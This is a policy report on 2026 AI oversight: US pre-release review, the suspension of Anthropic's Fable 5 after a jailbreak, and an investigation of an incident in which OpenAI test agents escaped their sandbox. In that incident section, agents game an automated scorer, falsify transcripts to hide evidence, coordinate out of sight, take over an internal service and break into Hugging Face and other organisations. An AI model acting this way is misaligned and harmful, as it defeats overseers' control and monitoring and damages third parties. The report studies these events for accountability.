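In May Trump postponed a signing ceremony because he feared that a similar policy would weaken America's lead in technology, according to Newsday. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that the draft at the time gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

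*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency specialising in codes and electronic spying, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model is covered, give the government early access, and help choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model before everyone else.

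The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have it before the public does, so a model could spend a month with the government and then several more weeks with selected companies.

The security case for such a delay is good. If a model can find flaws that nobody knew about, defenders who have it a few weeks early can fix them before attackers get the same tool. The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches. But the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous mainly because it could help someone make a pathogen might never qualify for review.

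The order also says it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the president could not have created one without a law authorising it, and the order cites none. Ten days later, the Commerce Department tried to rely on export law for the authority it needed.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

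On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

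On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

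The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule would normally require. The department had used these letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, so the letter covered foreign users in the country as well as those abroad, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

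The letter relied on powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using software over the internet, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged the legal framework plausible but doubted that it clearly covered remote use. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the order was in force so briefly that the courts had little time to test it.

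On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the order, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often.

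Fable 5 had needed no approval to launch, so the government had withdrawn a product after release, much as the FAA grounded the 737 MAX. But the model's return resembled approval, since Anthropic had to satisfy officials before it could offer Fable again. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovCon Wire. Other developers could see the risk of releasing a model while officials still had doubts.

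### GPT-5.6 waits for a green light

OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to officials for about a month and wanted to release it widely. Two White House offices pushed for a phased release instead, according to The Decoder. On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected to need government approval for each customer.

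CAISI then did more testing, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. A White House official objected to the phrase in a statement quoted in Axios' July *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that companies alone decide when to release their models.

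The official was right about the law. OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without breaking any licensing rule, whereas a drug company that sold a new drug without approval would be breaking the law. But OpenAI waited, and described the outcome as a green light. Fear of an export order can't fully explain this, because the company was already cooperating before Anthropic lost its models. It also had future releases to consider. In an interview described by Smillie (2026) in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, chief executive Sam Altman predicted, "Our next time through, our next model, it'll be much smoother."

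Drug companies have the same reason to keep the FDA happy, but the FDA's influence rests on a statute, with published standards and target dates for decisions. Officials reviewing GPT-5.6 had none of these.

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government restricted access | Three days after release | Before general release |
| How | Export-control letter | Request to the company |
| Customers with access at the start | None | About 20 companies |
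| Time until general access | 19 days | 13 days |

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and presented it to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting accepted it. However, they could not scan or photograph the document and later had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' September *Scoop* (2026).

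The executive order required secrecy for the benchmark but not for the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In September, a coalition of groups used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask for the framework's publication, arguing that Congress needed to see it while working on AI legislation. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

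Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended briefings. The framework covers closed models, which users can reach only through the developer or its partners, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition, according to Axios' August *Scoop* (2026). The framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download, but officials were considering adding them, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026).

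Leaving out open-weight models is hard to justify on safety grounds. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, but no developer can recall copies that other people have downloaded, so a check before release matters more for open models. But they would be hard to include, because Chinese companies make many of the best ones and have little reason to volunteer for an American review. The policy consultant Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them.

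It is also unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, a question Conner (2026) raises in *The Many Open Questions*. The answer matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. If American agencies insisted on testing models first, the institute would have less time to find anything those agencies had missed.

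### The accord and its auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the event, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

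The accord contained four commitments but no dates. On 3 December the White House published these deadlines, listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch for safety problems in its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
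| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping its promises |

The government's AI task force has also told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

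Auditors could check how a company behaves between launches, which a review before release does not do. But the auditors have no deadline, and they may start a month before the company has any minimum standards to audit. Each company also chooses its own auditor. Boeing's authorized representatives showed how hard it can be to check the company that pays you, even under a regulator with legal powers. The White House has considered making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

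### Who should be able to block a model

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the Fable order. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that officials used export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. If he was right about the danger, speed mattered, because attackers could have used the bypass immediately and a new regulation would have taken months.

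Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block a dangerous model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power earlier that month, with third-party assessments and protection against political favouritism. The company objected to how the government had acted, saying that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

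OpenAI accepted the limited preview of GPT-5.6 as a temporary step. It argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending computer systems. Altman sounded more relaxed after the launch, and said government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

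Critics on the right and left reached similar conclusions about what the government had created. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". Cato opposes an FDA for AI, but argues that under a formal approval system the government would at least have to give technical reasons and allow appeals. It also claims that companies that avoid the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. In the Fable case, Anthropic had let the government test its safeguards before launch. The case therefore suggests that taking part offers little protection, but it is poor evidence of retaliation against companies that stay out.

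*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Its main concern is that a president could abuse this power, and its hypothetical examples include secretly giving one political party early access to a powerful model and holding back a company that competes with a family investment. Both think tanks want Congress to set the rules, and the Center for American Progress would let courts review any restriction.

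### Delay, danger and discretion

The delays were short compared with drug reviews, where the FDA aims to decide most applications within ten months. But nineteen days matter more for an AI model, which a better one may replace within months. Fable's withdrawal was more disruptive than a delayed launch would have been, because businesses had already begun to use the model. The 13-day figure for GPT-5.6 may understate the delay, because nobody has said whether OpenAI would have launched earlier without the preceding month of meetings.

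The only specific problem publicly known to be behind these restrictions is the bypass of Fable's safeguards, which Amazon, not the government, found. Anthropic later gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including a small one of its own and a Chinese one, and all of them could do it. This is good evidence that the demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence that the bypass could never have unlocked anything worse. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the result. The company reports that CAISI considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Since the government has published no technical case of its own, the available evidence suggests that the withdrawal was probably a mistake.

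Even less is known about GPT-5.6. Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during its talks with officials but did not describe any. The changes may have fixed serious weaknesses or merely reassured people.

Politics may have influenced the action against Anthropic. The Pentagon had been in dispute with the company since February and had labelled it a "supply chain risk". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the export order, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But the warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and OpenAI faced restrictions two weeks later. Officials treated OpenAI more gently, but its model was not yet public. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether officials had good reasons for treating the two companies differently.

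Some secrecy is necessary, because a detailed benchmark could show attackers which models to use and how. But *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that export rules for encryption have long included public technical thresholds, which let developers work out whether the rules applied to them while the government kept its assessment methods secret. For AI models, the government has not published the threshold, the grounds for extending a review, any route of appeal, or the criteria for choosing the roughly 100 organisations with early access. It also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and recommends that independent research centres check the work.

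De Mooy would let a developer release its model when the review period ends unless officials invoke a specific legal power to stop it. American drug law had a similar default until 1962. Such a deadline would protect developers from open-ended delay, but it would be dangerous if reviewers were short-staffed or the tests were poor.

She also wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Economists could estimate the costs and benefits of faster drug approvals because they had data on review times and withdrawals. Nobody outside the government can yet make even a rough estimate of that kind for AI models.

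## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: investigation without an investigator

In July 2026, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. No American agency is responsible for investigating the causes of such incidents, as the NTSB is for air crashes. OpenAI ran its own investigation and invited in three outside researchers for six days, but it decided what they could examine.

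### From a test to an intrusion

The test measured how well agents could find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public models have to measure the agents' full ability, and it relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The agents got out of that environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they obtained credentials, ran code on production systems and copied four private code repositories.

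The immediate harm was limited. Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials and repaired the flaws, according to the security think tank CNAS (2026). But Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have done much more harm.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first. It went to the police and announced the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a worried customer. On 19 July an alert drew OpenAI's attention to agents tampering with its own infrastructure. While investigating the tampering, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July they realised that OpenAI's agents were probably the attackers. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

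Counted from the start of the intrusion, the detection lag at OpenAI was nine days. But staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier:

| Date | What OpenAI staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Let the work continue |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity came from a hacking test | Advised that there was no need to stop the test |
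| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Rebuilt the service with new restrictions and resumed the tests on 7 July |

Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, two days after the rebuild and six weeks after the first warning. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that the agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered.

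OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of the reasoning that models write down as they work. OpenAI estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An earlier alert would not necessarily have helped, since the June alert came two weeks before the break-in and staff let the test continue. Staff are now also expected to pause the activity by default if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and this change may matter more than the expanded monitoring.

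### Six days inside OpenAI

The outside researchers came from METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. OpenAI had asked for the investigation, and on 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test's design had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

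METR took no payment, but OpenAI let it use OpenAI's models for free to analyse the records. METR's researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. They also received about 1,300 transcripts, which record what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote down.

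The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6. Many had tasks that they could not complete in the intended way. The test's creators had not meant to include such tasks, but they estimate that these make up 30 to 40 percent of the total.

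Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer, and they used the board to divide up the work. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these projects, and its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway. Agents also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, apparently to test ways of hiding evidence from the scorer. METR found no sign of large-scale falsification but could not rule it out.

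There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 to search and summarise it, although GPT-5.6 was one of the models under investigation. METR reports that GPT-5.6's analysis contained many mistakes and sometimes took a transcript's account of events at face value. METR found no case of GPT-5.6 lying to the investigators, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

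OpenAI's choice of records affected the findings. On the first two visits, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received a much broader set. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the researchers' understanding "shifted greatly" during that visit. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, METR could have published a substantially different account.

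### What the investigators could not examine

The investigation officially covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. These official dates excluded the agents' message boards in May and their continued attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure until 19 July. The researchers could not run the internal model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. They could request data but could not search the company's systems themselves.

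They had also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage, the company's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. They did not examine how the behaviour had developed during training either. The Decoder described a post in which METR had set out what such investigations need, including the ability to search training data for similar incidents. METR also suggested experiments that remove parts of the data to see how a model's behaviour changes.

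OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the broad terms of the investigation. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. But METR also admits that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not face this pressure, because it would not need an invitation.

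OpenAI's own report, published the same day, is much shorter but covers a longer period, from April to late July. It is the main source for the missed warnings. METR did not see it before publication and did not check its claims. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate key findings, but OpenAI had hired CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers.

The report concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and says that OpenAI is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report quotes almost no reasoning from either the models or the staff, so readers learn that employees let the June test continue but not why. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also found evidence that its training may have accidentally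 reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack. The outside researchers had no mandate to check this.

In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, a critique in the newsletter Transformer, Jackson and Ford (2026) give OpenAI credit for inviting respected researchers. They accept that there may have been good reasons to limit the scope, since the task was enormous and time was short, but they object that a company with so much at stake "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw", and will also decide what to do about the findings. The effect of the third visit suggests that they are right to worry. OpenAI widened access when the researchers pointed out gaps, but another company could have refused.

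Trade secrets are a weak reason for keeping investigators out. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that inspectors already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect.

Future investigators may have worse evidence. METR depended heavily on the agents' written reasoning. Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to OpenAI that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was by the company's account "less monitorable". He added that safety researchers, including some who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, feared that technical changes in the model would make similar inquiries harder. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, eight days after the two reports appeared.

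### What later searches found

In early September outside researchers reported another case, in which agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website that they had used to communicate for weeks. According to Blumenthal's letter, the researchers suggest that OpenAI knew about this by June and took steps to cut off access. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases. It had refused to answer, according to a public post by one of them, described by Fortune (2026).

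Searches of old records also found earlier intrusions by Anthropic's models that the company had not detected at the time. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes how models from both companies escaped internal tests and hacked other businesses. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. One involved an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance system. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

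| Case | Starting point | Who found out later | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Intrusion began on 11 July | OpenAI, on 20 July | 9 days |
| German website | OpenAI apparently knew by June | The public, in early September | At least two months |
| Medicare portal | Breach in June | Australian government, in September | Two to four months |

Only the Hugging Face figure measures how long the developer took to detect an intrusion. The gap for the German website is a delay in disclosure, and the Medicare gap may combine slow detection with slow disclosure. The two kinds of delay need different remedies, because better monitoring would help a company find an intrusion sooner, while a duty to report would help only after the company had found it. Whichever delay was responsible, the Australian government could not check its systems for damage it did not know about.

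There may be many more cases. In September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to an Axios report quoted by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Most may be trivial, since an agent that tries a forbidden web address and fails could count as an episode, but somebody has to separate them from the serious ones.

METR's investigation used about $400,000 of OpenAI's computing credits in six days, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that rate, reviewing 20,000 transcripts would cost about $6 million, excluding staff. The real figure could be far lower, because most transcripts would need only a quick automated check and METR spent some of the credits analysing the message board. OpenAI could easily afford either amount, but it would be a serious expense for a non-profit or a small government office unless the company under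 investigation gave it free credits.

### Official inquiries

Several public bodies have opened inquiries:

| Body | Main purpose | What it has asked for or can do |
|---|---|---|
| Senate subcommittee on disaster management | Examine OpenAI's handling of the attack and wider warnings about existential risk | Sent 16 questions and a request for internal documents |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Find out whether AI companies have treated consumers unfairly or deceptively | Can demand information and seek civil penalties |
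| State attorneys general | Enforce state law, with Alabama and Montana treating the incident as a data breach | California has issued a subpoena and Florida has sought a court order |

Josh Hawley, the Republican who chairs the Senate subcommittee, called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and set a deadline of 1 October for answers, Axios reported. He also complained that the outside investigators had seen too little of what led to the attack and what followed it, according to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. A Senate inquiry can make documents public, but its scope depends heavily on its chair's interests, and Hawley's letter covers the possible extinction of humanity as well as a failed security test.

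The FTC's investigation is broader and less closely tied to the Hugging Face attack. The agency opened it in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that a spokesperson gave no further details. Consumer law fits the attack poorly, because the victim was another company and the agents were not in a product that anyone had bought. It fits better if a company misled customers about how safe its models were.

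The FTC also plans to request information from METR, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). The agency has good reason to want METR's evidence. But if outside researchers' notes can reach an enforcement agency, companies have less reason to give those researchers access, and employees have less reason to speak freely. Aviation reduces this problem by separating investigation from blame, but none of the official inquiries into OpenAI does this.

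### Proposals for a permanent investigator

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, warned that what the public and policymakers learned depended on voluntary disclosure. It urged Congress to ask whether OpenAI had any rules for reporting such incidents to its leaders, the victims and the government, and whether staff had followed them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, said the public should not have to rely on companies to share data or invite outsiders in.

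The White House's AI task force has told developers to disclose incidents immediately. Immediate disclosure could have shortened the Australian government's wait if OpenAI knew about the breach. It would not have revealed Anthropic's earlier intrusions any sooner, because Anthropic did not know about them. Blumenthal's proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would go further and require independent audits. Others have called for a federal agency to investigate AI incidents, and a bill introduced in November would create a review board for cyber and AI incidents.

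Creating a board would matter less than giving it powers that METR lacked. METR had expertise and OpenAI's cooperation, but it could not choose the dates, demand records or publish without OpenAI's consent. A board with those powers could have followed the evidence back to May and asked why managers restarted the tests. It would also need enough computing power to search millions of records, preferably without relying on a model from the company under investigation.

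Even then, it could not copy the aviation safety board's methods completely. That board often takes a year or more to finish an investigation, and by then an AI developer may have replaced the model several times. An AI board would probably need to issue urgent findings within weeks and give the full explanation later. It would also have to choose a few serious cases from tens of thousands of episodes, so the selection rules would be important. If companies made the first selection, the board would never hear about cases they wrongly dismissed, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

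### "Rogue" agents and management decisions

News reports and politicians often describe the agents as "rogue". Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that this language helps OpenAI. If investigators mainly ask why a model misbehaved, the attack looks like something new and strange that nobody could have predicted. They would start with the decisions people made. They count 64 days from the first warning on 26 May until OpenAI shut down the last active version of the research model on 29 July.

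Khlaaf makes a similar argument in an interview published by the AI Now Institute. She says that basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident and that talk of autonomous models lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products seem extremely powerful.

OpenAI's own report supports much of this. The company trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It then ran tests with safeguards switched off, including some impossible tasks, in an environment where it had already found agents communicating. After discovering that the agents had taken over an internal service, it restarted the tests within two days. Nguyen and colleagues point out that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. An outside body that could take confidential complaints, as inspectors general do, might have heard from such employees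 earlier.

The argument goes too far if it treats the models' behaviour as a distraction. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. OpenAI could have shut them down, but when it tried to contain them on 5 and 6 July, they found another way out almost at once. Anyone planning to use a similar model needs to know that it may keep looking for forbidden routes after the first one is closed. A full investigation would cover the managers' decisions as well as the model's behaviour. METR studied the behaviour, but OpenAI kept the review of the decisions to itself.

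### What a gate would have changed

Requiring approval before release would not have stopped the attack. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the company would never have submitted it for approval. The rest ran on GPT-5.6, which had just been through the federal government's informal review. But officials had reviewed the product with its safeguards on, including some that were turned off for the agents in the test.

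A release gate could make this kind of accident more likely. To judge a model's most dangerous abilities, a regulator has to test it at its limits with safeguards switched off. More of these tests would mean more opportunities for an escape unless the test environment is secure. The approval process would therefore need rules for the tests themselves, much as governments license laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

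Another possibility is to require approval before a company uses a model internally. OpenAI already has a risk policy with a "critical" level of danger. After the attack, Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Fortune that the models seemed to have reached that level. OpenAI did not say whether it agreed. A regulator could make that judgement instead, but nobody knows how capable a new model is until someone has tested it. The first tests would therefore have to take place under strict containment, with fewer restrictions only if the results justified them.

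The best time to require approval was before the tests restarted on 7 July. OpenAI had just found that agents had taken administrator control of one of its systems, and it resumed the tests after a quick repair. An authority with the power to keep the tests suspended could have demanded evidence that the repair worked, as the FAA did before letting the 737 MAX fly again. An independent attempt to get past the new restrictions might have exposed the remaining weakness. But OpenAI would have had to report the 5 July discovery at once, and the authority would have needed people ready to examine it, because the agents were back on the internet the day after the restart.

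## AI laws in force: the European Union, California and China

The European Union, California and China all had binding rules on general-purpose AI when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. China requires an official review before a chatbot is released to the public, but the review mostly covers the text the chatbot produces. The EU and California let developers release models without permission and rely on them to report what goes wrong.

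| | Before release | Reports afterwards | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU (models with systemic risk) | Developer tests the model and documents its risks | Serious incidents, "without undue delay" | European Commission can request withdrawal, backed by fines |
| California | Developer publishes a safety framework and a transparency report | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | None in SB 53 |
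| China | Security assessment and filing with the regulator | Illegal content | Regulator can refuse the filing or suspend the service |

### Systems and models in the EU

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems and another for the models inside them. A system is a product with a particular use, such as software that ranks job applicants. A model is the trained component that could power that software and many other products.

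If the EU AI Act classes a system as high-risk, the provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The provider tests the system, documents how it works, arranges human oversight and declares that the system meets the requirements. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Outside assessors mainly review some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as medical devices.

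Companies do not have to meet the high-risk duties yet. In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The strictest cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, explains how to meet these duties. Signatories normally send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they release the model, but they do not have to wait for a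 reply.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. The Commission's online edition of the Act sets them out in three articles. Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and information. Under Article 92, the office can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts and obtain access to the source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also accept a developer's promise to reduce a risk and make the promise binding.

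The first test of these powers came quickly. In October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), drawing on the same report, says the office sent both companies requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases.

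### California's "trust but verify"

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessment of those risks. Every three months, it normally sends the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

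California's SB 53 does not say how safe a model has to be. A developer could report that its new model poses a serious risk and release it the same day, if its own framework allowed this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects to this gap and argues that a federal law should let agencies set and enforce standards. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

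Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law, so the public sees only an annual summary.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team might not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. A California State Assembly analysis shows that the amendments removed protection for contractors and cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

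The case for such a light law is that officials don't yet know enough to write a stricter one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes this as an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but those that wait leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned, first set out this approach.

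California has so far mostly trusted AI companies to comply rather than checking that they do. SB 53 does not require outside audits, and Cal OES cannot use it to order a technical investigation. At a hearing in August 2026, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Singer and colleagues call the law a "critical first step" but say California needs better evaluations and more information about serious incidents. One of them now works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic.

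### China's filing system

China regulates chatbots largely as a form of public communication. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company needs a security assessment and must file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, these requirements apply to most public chatbots. The final step is officially a filing, but it works like an approval because the company must wait for the regulator to accept it.

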